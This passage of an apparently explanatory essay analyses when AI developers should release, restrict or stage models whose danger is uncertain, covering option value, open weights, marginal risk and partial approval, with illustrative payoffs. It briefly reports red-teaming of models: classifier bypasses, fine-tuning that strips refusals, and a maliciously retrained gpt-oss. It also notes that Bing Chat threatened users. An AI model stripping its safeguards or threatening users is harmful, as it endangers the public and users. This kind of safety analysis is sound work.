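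The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard approximation, they would have needed roughly four times as many participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A developer who treated "no significant difference" in such a trial as a clear result would miss most models that doubled the odds.

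The trial's results could also be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to its size. Success was easier for participants than it would be for a real attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. But participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. More practised users might have got more help. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

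The results appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. The participants had started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only near the end. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all released newer models by the time the results were public. A trial like this can still show how well cheaper tests predict how much a model helps people in practice, but it usually takes too long to settle whether to release the model it tests.

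### How testing effort affects early warning

Developers also need tests for abilities their models do not have yet, or they may notice too late that a model has passed a capability threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how the chance of a late warning depends on testing effort. They place danger on a single scale and give each level a test sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect that a model has reached that level. The evaluator estimates a model's danger as the highest level that any test has detected.

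If the sensitivity is a constant r, the threshold is y* and the model's true level is y, the chance that the tests have not yet detected the crossing is

e^(−r(y − y*))

The chance of a miss therefore falls quickly as the tests become more sensitive and as the model moves further past the threshold. If the sensitivity varies, the calculation uses its sum over all the levels between y* and y.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers, using a scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. They measure the delay by how far models have moved past the threshold, on average, when a test first detects the crossing.

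| Testing effort | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| High at every level | Close to zero | 0.5 |
| Low at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| High up to level 6, almost none above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| Low up to level 6, almost none above | About 40% | 1.27 |

Low-effort testing works fairly well if it continues at every level, because later tests can catch a crossing that earlier ones missed, but it works badly if testing stops soon after the threshold. The delay in the last row is shorter than in the second only because it excludes the many crossings that nobody detects. If the threshold lies above the point where testing drops off, the chance of missing the crossing rises above 80%.

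The newest models of spring 2026 had reached the top of what AISI's narrow cyber tasks could measure, and AISI is now building harder simulations with active defences. A developer that only writes tests for what its current models can do will probably have to build harder ones in a hurry. But under this model of testing, putting all the effort into tests for the most extreme dangers is also a mistake, because the developer then has little idea how close it is to the threshold until a model is well past it.

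The model assumes that tests never raise false alarms and that danger can be measured on one scale. Nobody knows the tests' real sensitivities, so a developer cannot use the model to decide how many tests to build. Bova and colleagues also point out that an early warning may not help, because a developer facing a deadline may dismiss it as a false alarm and look for evidence to support the dismissal.

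### Acting as though the threshold has been passed

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both used precautionary classification for models that might have passed a threshold for biological weapons.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections before it had determined whether the model passed the weapons threshold for that level. Under Anthropic's policy, each level required a set of protections. The ASL-3 threshold for weapons was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model needed the ASL-3 protections if it passed this threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below it.

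Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company could rule out a need for ASL-4 protections for Claude Opus 4, but not for the less strict ASL-3 protections. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the ASL-3 threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the relevant tests, and some outside red-teamers thought it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. The paper also notes that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine which side it is on.

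Anthropic released Opus 4 anyway, with stronger safeguards. Classifiers blocked a narrow range of help with biological weapons. The company paid outsiders to report ways around them, exempted some vetted users, and strengthened protection against theft of the model's weights. It called the decision "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Anthropic could remove the extra protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

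OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks for its users. The company rated a model's capability in biology as "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that the product could do this, according to the launch's safety report, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusals of suspicious requests and systems that flagged possible misuse for expert review. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same classification, according to that model's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5*.

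The Hong trial later tested some of these models with their classifiers off. It could have provided the missing evidence, but its results were inconclusive and came nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. If Anthropic had delayed the release until then, its customers would have waited and the company still would not have known whether the precaution was necessary.

Precautionary classification helps because it gives the developer another option besides restricting the model or releasing it with its existing safeguards. In the running example, general release became worth 4.5 units when better safeguards reduced the chance of danger from 20% to 5%. Even if those safeguards cost 1 unit through blocked legitimate requests and extra computing, release would be worth 3.5, more than the 2 units from restriction. (All these figures are illustrative.)

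The benefit depends on the safeguards working, though. Testers found a few potentially effective ways around Anthropic's classifiers, and the company says it found fixes. A developer that relies on precautionary classification can worry less about how dangerous its model is, but it needs much better evidence about its safeguards. This evidence may be easier to get, since the developer can keep paying people to attack the safeguards.

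### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was safely below the threshold before it could use weaker protections. People disagree about whether governments should also put the burden of proof on companies. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. In the same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. A good reason to require such evidence is that a restriction based on a mistaken fear can block useful work for years.

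Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a good record can be misleading when failures are rare but severe. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches contributed to engineers neglecting warnings before the tenth. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

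Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They argue that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. Process regulation, such as registering models, reporting incidents and having outsiders assess risks, would produce some of the evidence that both sides want. Bommasani and his co-authors also call for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that this proposal does not specify any role for regulators.

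This argument gives only limited support to a ban on releasing a particular model, because such a ban is substantive regulation. A developer deciding about its own model is in a different position, because it can run the tests itself and must decide what to do with the model even if they don't settle the question.

The size of the possible losses is a better guide to who should have to provide evidence than a general rule about the burden of proof. With the running example's illustrative payoffs, the developer should restrict the model if the probability that it is dangerous is above 7.3%, so releasing it requires good evidence of safety. If releasing a dangerous model caused a loss of 1 unit instead of 100, that threshold would be about 73%, and critics would need good evidence of danger. People who want proof of danger before restricting anything are therefore often assuming, perhaps without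 noticing, that the worst outcome isn't very bad.

The choice of rule also affects which tests developers run. Developers have a reason not to look very hard for dangers if they can release anything that nobody has shown to be dangerous, and a reason to choose tests that a model will pass if they must show that it is safe. Independent assessment would help with both problems, but only if the assessors can choose their own tests and publish unwelcome results.

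## Waiting when a release cannot be undone

A developer can release a restricted model later, but it can't recall weights it has published. The gain from keeping a choice open until the decision maker knows more is called option value, and it can make waiting worthwhile even when release looks better than restriction on today's evidence.

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when nobody knows how much people will later value it undeveloped. The planner can put off building but can't restore the land after building on it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves the project if its expected benefits exceed its costs. Arrow and Fisher showed that this test is too lenient when better information is coming, because it compares building now with never building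 and ignores the option of waiting. Henry made a similar argument in the same year. Economists call the gain from waiting "quasi-option value", and according to the OECD it requires uncertainty, an irreversible action and a chance to learn more.

### Three months of waiting

Suppose the developer in the running example thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is dangerous and will know for certain in three months. The illustrative payoffs over 12 months are still +10 for releasing a benign model, −100 for releasing a dangerous one and +2 for restricting either.

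An irreversible release today is worth 10 − 110 × 0.05 = 4.5. That beats permanent restriction, which is worth 2. If the developer waits instead, it earns 0.5 from three months of restricted access. It then releases the model if it is benign, for 7.5 over the remaining nine months, or keeps restricting it if it is dangerous, for 1.5:

0.5 + 0.95 × 7.5 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 7.7

Waiting is therefore better than releasing by 3.2 units, even though releasing is better than never releasing.

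The wait costs 2 units if the model is benign and saves 102 if it is dangerous, so it pays whenever the chance of danger is above 2/104, or about 1.9%. Without the prospect of evidence, the break-even probability was 7.3%. A developer that compares release only with permanent restriction will go wrong everywhere between those two figures. For a wait of t years, the break-even probability is

8t / (102 + 8t)

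At a 5% chance of danger, the developer should be willing to wait up to about eight months for evidence that settles the question.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines option value as the value of waiting when the decision maker will use whatever information arrives, minus the value of waiting when they will not. A developer that waits three months and then releases the model anyway, having learned nothing, gets 0.5 + 0.75 × 4.5, or about 3.9. The option value is therefore 7.7 − 3.9 = 3.8. A developer that ignored future evidence could correct its mistake by subtracting 3.8 from the value it assigns to the irreversible release.

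A positive option value doesn't always make waiting the right choice. Fisher and Hanemann were replying to the economist Freeman, who had confused option value, which can't be negative, with the overall advantage of waiting, which can be. If the chance of danger in the example were 1%, option value would be about 0.8, but releasing at once would still be better than waiting by about 1 unit. Arrow and Fisher had also said that an irreversible action may be worth taking.

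*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that option value also differs from the value of information for the whole decision. In the example, the best choice without further evidence is to release now, which yields 4.5, so the evidence improves the outcome by only 3.2.

### Whether evidence arrives without a release

In the cases so far, the evidence arrives whatever the developer does. Fisher and Hanemann call this "independent learning". For example, biologists can study whether wild plants have medicinal uses without anyone building on the land. They contrast this with "dependent learning", where only development produces the information. An oil company, for instance, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site off the California coast holds enough oil.

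If the danger would become apparent only through use of the model, the developer learns nothing by waiting. At a 5% chance of danger, waiting three months is then worth 3.9, less than the 4.5 from an irreversible release today.

The developer does much better if it can withdraw the release. Three months of release are worth 0.25 × 4.5, or about 1.1, and responding in the best way once the truth is known adds 7.2, for a total of 8.3. Releasing is then better even than waiting for evidence that arrives by itself, because the public gets three more months of use from a model that is probably benign.

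| Illustrative expected value over 12 months | 5% chance of danger | 20% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 4.5 | −12 |
| Release now, and withdraw the model after three months if it is dangerous | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Wait three months while evidence arrives by itself | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Wait three months when only use gives evidence | 3.9 | 2 |
| Restrict for all 12 months | 2 | 2 |

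At 20%, waiting is clearly best if evidence will arrive whether or not the capability is used. If evidence can be gathered only through use, the developer's best choice is a release that it can withdraw, which is worth 3.3 units, compared with 2 for permanent restriction. That release is worth 1.3 units more but carries a one-in-five chance of losing 25 units during the three-month trial.

The decision therefore depends on whether the developer can reverse the release and whether evidence will arrive without a release. The next table gives the highest chance of danger at which releasing now is the best choice, using the same illustrative payoffs.

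| | Evidence arrives by itself | Only use gives evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer cannot reverse the release | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| The developer can reverse the release | 7.3% | 23.9% |

The original figure of 7.3% appears twice because in those two cases the developer's choice doesn't affect how it can use the evidence later. The other two figures differ by a factor of more than twelve, even though the model and the possible disaster are the same. People who argue about whether 5% or 10% is an acceptable risk may really disagree about which of these four situations they are in.

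These results assume that the developer learns the whole truth in three months and that withdrawing the model stops all harm. Weaker evidence makes waiting less valuable but may still justify it. If the wait yields only a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of benign ones, waiting is worth about 6.2 at a 5% chance of danger and 4.3 at 20%. In both cases, waiting is better than releasing irreversibly or restricting permanently. The results depend more on the second assumption, that withdrawal stops all harm.

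Even evidence said to arrive "by itself" has to be produced by someone, and Fisher and Hanemann point out that independent research takes money and planning. A developer that says it is waiting for evidence should be able to name the study and say when it will finish.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irreversible release, because users can keep sharing copies even if every website stops offering the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) add in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer doesn't normally see how people use an open model, because users can run it on their own computers.

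Open release is a poor way for a developer to learn from use. With a hosted release, the developer can see what customers ask for and respond. If a danger can be discovered only through use, that is a stronger reason to run a hosted trial than to publish the weights.

Outside researchers learn things from open weights that they couldn't learn otherwise. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in July 2026, gives the example of research that depended on direct access to weights and showed how easily people can remove a model's refusals. But such findings can only make later models safer, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are released.

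Evidence can keep arriving after the decision, as a recent Chinese release shows. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model but held back the weights, saying that the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the company published the weights two weeks later. According to the company's own figures, the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for the previous version.

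Anthropic then ran its own tests, in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while preserving most of the model's ordinary abilities. Kumari (2026) reported these findings in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* on 1 October, more than a month after the weights went public. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. The results came too late to affect Z.ai's decision to release the weights, and it is not clear that they would have changed it, since Z.ai already knew that the model had improved sharply.

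*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) presents the same release as an example of good practice. Vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.ai, so this is partly the company's account of itself. Two weeks is also little time to learn from wider access.

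Delaying a release gives a developer fewer ways to make an open model safer than a model it hosts itself. Anthropic could use its pause in releases to improve classifiers that run on its own servers, but anyone who downloads a model can switch such classifiers off. Tse and colleagues report that training a model on a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training. Researchers have also restored supposedly deleted knowledge by training models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

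Removing dangerous material before training seems to have a longer-lasting effect, but it is too late to do this once a model is trained. The developer also has to remove enough. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as the company's o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not halved.

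### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss twice in 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that OpenAI cited safety concerns for the delay it announced that summer. OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019.

Attackers could retrain gpt-oss, so testing only the unmodified model would not have been enough. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to build the most dangerous version they could. They assumed an attacker with expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain an existing model but couldn't build one as good from scratch.

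The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities stayed about the same. They then trained it further in biology, giving it a web browser and specialist questions. Some of these questions asked it to find errors that another OpenAI model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

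The biology training helped, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that also had a browser.

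The cybersecurity training made little difference. The model scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

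OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" capability threshold in both areas, so the comparison with o3 was evidence that even a maliciously retrained gpt-oss would stay below that threshold. The comparison with other open models suggested that release would add little to what attackers could already download. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release, along with other factors. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

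The study produced evidence about an irreversible release without making one, and option value justifies waiting for such evidence. It could not establish an upper limit on the risk, because the training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and the researchers did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers can also keep working on the same weights for years, using methods that did not exist in August 2025. The comparison with other open models was more cautious, because the researchers gave only gpt-oss the special training, which if anything made it look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was.

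### Marginal risk

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues argued that the important quantity is marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond that of existing tools and closed models. An analyst should first name the threat and the likely attackers, and then describe the risk and defences that exist without the model. The analyst can then assess what the model adds, how hard that would be to defend against, and which assumptions the answer relies on. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out part of this analysis.

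Using this approach, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent, because people could easily adapt open image models to depict a particular person. They found little from automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models for such searches, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to these tools. The tests of GLM-5.3 make the judgement about software flaws out of date as a description of what open models can do, but they do not show that attackers have used the models this way.

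Marginal risk can change a decision greatly. Suppose a similar model is already free to download, so that nine-tenths of the harm would happen anyway. In the running example, the loss from releasing a dangerous model falls from 100 to 10, and the break-even probability rises from 7.3% to 40%. But the existing model probably provides much of the benefit too. If release adds only a tenth as much benefit and a tenth as much harm, relative to restriction, the break-even probability returns to 7.3%. These figures are illustrative. A developer should account for the existing model when estimating both harm and benefit. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way of weighing marginal benefits against marginal risks and does not cover unknown dangers.

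Repeated use of the argument creates another problem, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Thinking Machines released the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026 after concluding that it was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. The company had tested versions trained to comply with harmful requests, and four outside organisations had also tested the model. Since late August, a developer making the same comparison could include GLM-5.3 in the baseline, which would make a more dangerous model look acceptable. If each new model were only 5% more capable than the best open one, capability would double in about fifteen releases, though no single release would look like a large step.

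Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Option value makes the danger more serious, because nobody can lower the baseline after an open release raises it. Developers therefore have more reason to wait when their model would raise the baseline than when it would only match it.

### Rules for opening weights

In a 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It proposed that the government monitor the risks, evaluate the evidence and act if the danger grew. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for the report.

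Under the NTIA's approach, the government could still regulate later, but developers could keep publishing weights while it watched, so action after a warning could affect only models not yet released. This works if the warning signs appear before the first seriously dangerous release. If the first clear evidence comes from attacks using a downloaded model, it will be too late to keep that model closed, however quickly the government then acts.

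In a proposal dated July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026, Özcan and colleagues argue that how openly a developer releases a model should depend on how safe the developer has shown it to be. Most models could remain open. If a frontier model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank check who receives their data. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, without obtaining its weights. Some future models might never be safe enough for open release.

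This proposal preserves more option value than the NTIA's, but the kind of restricted access matters. A researcher who downloads the weights can leak them. Kapoor and colleagues note that when Meta limited its first LLaMA model to approved users in 2023, the restriction proved hard to enforce. A developer should therefore treat downloads by vetted users as potentially irreversible. The sandbox is safer in this respect because the developer keeps the only copy of the weights and can close the sandbox.

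Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a model in the green zone if the risk would stay broadly acceptable even after malicious retraining. In the yellow zone they restrict or stage the release, and in the red zone they suspend it. An open model should also count as passing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because more people can alter it and the developer has fewer ways to respond. The running example gives another reason for a lower threshold. If more evidence will arrive anyway, the highest acceptable chance of danger is 1.9% for a release the developer cannot reverse and 7.3% for one it can, even if both would do harm at the same rate.

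These proposals do not specify how much evidence is enough, which is the hardest threshold to set. Thinking Machines also wants to widen access only when evidence supports each step, but it has not yet said how much evidence each step requires or what should stop the process. Without such a threshold, a rule to wait for evidence could become a permanent ban.

### How reversible is a hosted release?

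Defenders of open weights can reply that hosted releases are partly irreversible too, since customers keep what they have already learned. Some companies also let customers retrain hosted models. Tse and colleagues note that this can override the safety training, and they describe the contrast between open and hosted models as "less clean in practice".

Other developers can also copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. Thinking Machines did this openly with Inkling, using data from open models such as China's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The method requires only answers, so in principle it also works on a hosted model, unless the provider notices and closes the accounts involved. If somebody publishes the copy's weights, withdrawing the original won't remove the copy.

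The running example shows how much this matters. Suppose a fraction f of the harm that a dangerous model would have done in the remaining nine months happens even after the developer withdraws it. At a 20% chance of danger, the three-month trial is then worth

3.3 − 15f

If f is more than about 9%, the trial is worse than permanent restriction. At a 5% chance of danger, the trial is worse than waiting for independent evidence if f is more than about 17%. All these figures are illustrative. So a hosted release can be much easier to reverse than open weights but still not reversible enough to justify a trial.

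How much harm a developer can prevent by cutting off access to a model probably varies a lot between dangers. An attacker who needs a model to run hundreds of break-ins loses that help when the developer closes the account, but written instructions for making a pathogen could remain useful for decades. The case for releasing a hosted model and learning from its use is strongest when the harm depends on continued access and staff would spot it quickly.

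The trial in the example also gives the model to every customer on the first day, which may be far more exposure than the developer needs in order to learn. Fisher and Hanemann make the same point about land. When only development yields information, the right amount to develop depends on how much development is needed to learn something useful. For example, a company can drill one exploratory well without committing to develop the whole coast.

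## Why partial release can beat all or nothing

Patients in the United States can seldom get a new drug outside a trial until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Once the FDA decides, the company can sell as much of the drug as it likes or none at all. In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, the economist Charles Manski (2007) proposed replacing this single decision with a sales limit that changes as evidence comes in. He made the case again in a 2009 article of the same name, arguing that patients would get useful drugs earlier and companies would have a reason to run longer studies.

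Manski points out that the FDA can discover a wrong approval from what happens to patients, but a wrong rejection is often permanent because people stop taking the drug and nobody learns more about it. A developer that withholds a harmless model has the same problem if the only way to learn that the model is harmless is to let people use it.

His argument for treating some patients and not others uses regret, or opportunity loss, which is how far a choice falls short of the best one for the true state of the world. The minimax-regret rule, which Leonard Savage suggested in 1951, picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

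Manski illustrates the minimax-regret rule with an invented disease called x-pox. One of two treatments saves everyone who takes it and the other saves no one, but the planner doesn't know which is which. A planner who wants the highest expected number of survivors gives everyone the treatment that seems more likely to work, even if the odds are 51 to 49, so the whole population could die. A planner who follows the minimax-regret rule gives each treatment to half the population, so half the people certainly survive and half certainly die.

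### The share that minimises the worst regret

In the running example, suppose the developer gives general access to a fraction s of users and restricts the rest, and that benefit and harm both grow in proportion to s. With the illustrative payoffs, the outcome is worth 2 + 8s if the model is benign and 2 − 102s if it is dangerous, so the regret is 8(1 − s) for a benign model and 102s for a dangerous one.

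Widening access reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

8(1 − s) = 102s

This gives s = 8/110, or about 7.3% of users. The worst regret is then about 7.4, compared with 8 for restricting everyone and 102 for releasing to everyone. Manski proves that, in general, the share is the largest possible gain divided by the sum of the largest possible gain and the largest possible loss.

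The share equals the break-even probability because both solve the same equation, which depends only on the gain of 8 and the loss of 102. At the break-even probability p, the expected gain from release, 8(1 − p), equals the expected loss, 102p, which is the equation above with p in place of s. An opponent who set the chance of danger to maximize the developer's average regret would also choose 7.3%, because at that probability the average regret is 7.4 whatever share the developer picks.

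The 7.3% share is not an estimate of how dangerous the model is, because the rule that produces it doesn't use probabilities. A developer who puts the danger at 1% would get the same share as one who puts it at 50%.

### Three decision rules compared

The table applies three decision rules (expected value, minimax regret and maximin) to the same illustrative payoffs. Maximin picks the option with the best worst-case payoff.

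| Who gets general access | Payoff if benign | Payoff if dangerous | Worst regret | Expected value at 5% danger | Expected value at 20% danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | −100 | 102 | 4.5 | −12 |
| 7.3% of users | 2.6 | −5.4 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Nobody | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Expected value favours releasing to everyone at a 5% chance of danger and to nobody at 20%. Maximin favours releasing to nobody in both cases. It depends only on the worst outcome, so the result would be the same if a benign release were worth 1,000 units instead of 10. Minimax regret also depends on the possible gain, so the share of people it favours releasing to would rise to about 91% at 1,000 units.

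The table gives little reason to use minimax regret if the developer has a usable estimate of the danger. The 7.3% share is never the best option by expected value, and its worst regret is only 0.6 lower than that of full restriction. Manski intends the rule for planners who have no good basis for a probability. A developer with inconclusive tests may well be in that position, but would still need to know the largest possible loss, which is also disputed. The share depends on that loss just as the break-even probability does.

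AI researchers have begun using the criterion for related problems. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses it to choose fixed rules for dividing computing power between research and safety work before anyone knows how effective the safety work will be. The paper measures regret in percentage points of catastrophe probability.

Expected value can also favour a partial release if harm grows faster than the number of users. Suppose, again for illustration, that doubling the number of users quadruples the loss, so that the payoff for a dangerous model is 2 − 102s². At a 20% chance of danger, the best option is to release to about 16% of users, which has an expected value of 2.5, compared with 2 for restricting everyone. This might describe a harm that society can absorb in small amounts, such as a moderate increase in fraud.

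### When one attacker is enough

Some harms, such as the release of a pathogen or the shutdown of a hospital network, might take only one capable group with access, and a thousand more users would add little to the damage.

Suppose that ten people would use a dangerous model for an attack, and any one of them could cause the whole loss. (All the figures here are illustrative.) If the developer chooses users by lottery, the chance that at least one attacker gets access is

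1 − (1 − s)¹⁰

With 7.3% of users admitted, this chance is 53%, so the regret if the model is dangerous is about 54 instead of 7.4. The share that minimises the worst regret falls to about 0.8%, where the worst regret is 7.9, almost the same as for restricting everyone.

A lottery that admits half the users does even worse than general release. At a 20% chance of danger, it is worth about −15, compared with −12 for releasing to everyone, because it gives up half the benefit and prevents almost none of the harm.

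Now suppose the developer vets people instead. It still admits half of the ordinary users, but each attacker has only a 1% chance of getting through. The release is then worth about 3.2, more than the 2 from restriction. Almost the same number of people get access as in the lottery, but the release is worth over 18 units more because attackers are much less likely to be among them. For harms like these, a developer should care much more about who gets access than about how many people do.

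Vetting users makes a partial release less informative about what would happen in a full one. Manski favours random selection partly because the patients who get the drug are then typical of everyone who might take it later, whereas volunteers in a trial may not be. Vetted users of an AI model are even less typical. If hospitals and universities use a model for a month without incident, that is weak evidence about what criminals would do with it.

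### Changing the share as evidence arrives

Manski applies the minimax-regret rule separately to each year's patients, using what is known by then. In one of his invented examples, patients on the existing treatment live an average of 3.5 of the next five years. Patients on a new drug live an average of 4.3 of those years, but at first the planner knows only that this average is between 0 and 5.

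| Years since the drug's introduction | Possible average survival with the new drug (years) | Share of new patients who get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% |

The share dips after the first year even though fewer patients died on the new drug than on the old one, because the deaths on the new drug lower the best result still possible. Later the range narrows and the share rises quickly. In slides on the National Academies website, Manski calls this process "adaptive diversification".

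The rule can be slow to abandon a treatment that isn't worth its cost. In a second example, a drug for a chronic disease costs $5,000 per person, which is more than its benefits are worth if society values a year of healthy life at $10,000. Under the rule, the planner still gives the drug to 65% of patients at the start and to 74% in year 12, and stops only in year 18, when the planner knows that the drug isn't worth the money. A developer facing a severe harm couldn't accept such a delay.

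Manski suggests a simpler version for the FDA. A company would receive a licence to sell up to a set quantity of a drug for a limited time, such as a year, while longer trials continued. An expert board would judge which outcomes were still possible, and the FDA would use the rule to set the next quantity. An AI developer could similarly cap the number of accounts with access to a capability and let that access expire unless a review renews it.

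One objection to a fractional rule is that it treats similar people differently, giving a drug to one patient and refusing it to another. Manski replies that both patients had the same chance beforehand, and that societies already use lotteries for jury service and have used them for military drafts. A developer that vets its users can't make the same reply, because a small company without the right credentials never had an equal chance of access.

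Manski also admits that his rule may not be best over the long run. It is designed only to do as well as possible for each year's patients, even when accepting a worse result for them would produce evidence that helps later patients. In a large population, this limitation hardly matters for common outcomes, because even a small share of patients provides plenty of data. It matters more for misuse, because a few thousand users may include no attackers.

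### When time reveals the harm

Economists have also studied how quickly society should adopt a technology while its harms are still coming to light. In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, nobody knows whether a new technology will lead to a disaster. If there is going to be one, it arrives at a random time, so every month without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Let μ₀ be the initial probability of a disaster and λ the rate at which it arrives if it is coming. After a quiet period of length t, the probability is

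μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

Suppose a capability initially has a 20% chance of being one that would cause a disaster, and that the disaster would arrive after one year on average. One year without a disaster lowers the probability to about 8.4%, and a second lowers it to about 3.3%.

Some sectors of the economy that adopt a technology will be unable to switch back after a disaster. A sector should therefore adopt the technology only once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, including the loss from being stuck with the technology. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt it first. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. For AI, this supports releasing a model's least dangerous functions first.

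If potential damage is large and grows with the technology's capability, faster improvement eventually makes slower adoption better. Faster improvement makes a possible disaster worse. It also puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a short delay now gives up a smaller share of that value. Unregulated firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that sector-specific taxes could correct this. If such taxes are impossible, a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can still help.

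The advice to go slowly depends on the assumption that society learns at the same rate regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That seems reasonable for dangers that testers can reproduce, but not for those that appear only when many people use a model in ways nobody planned.

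### When use reveals the harm

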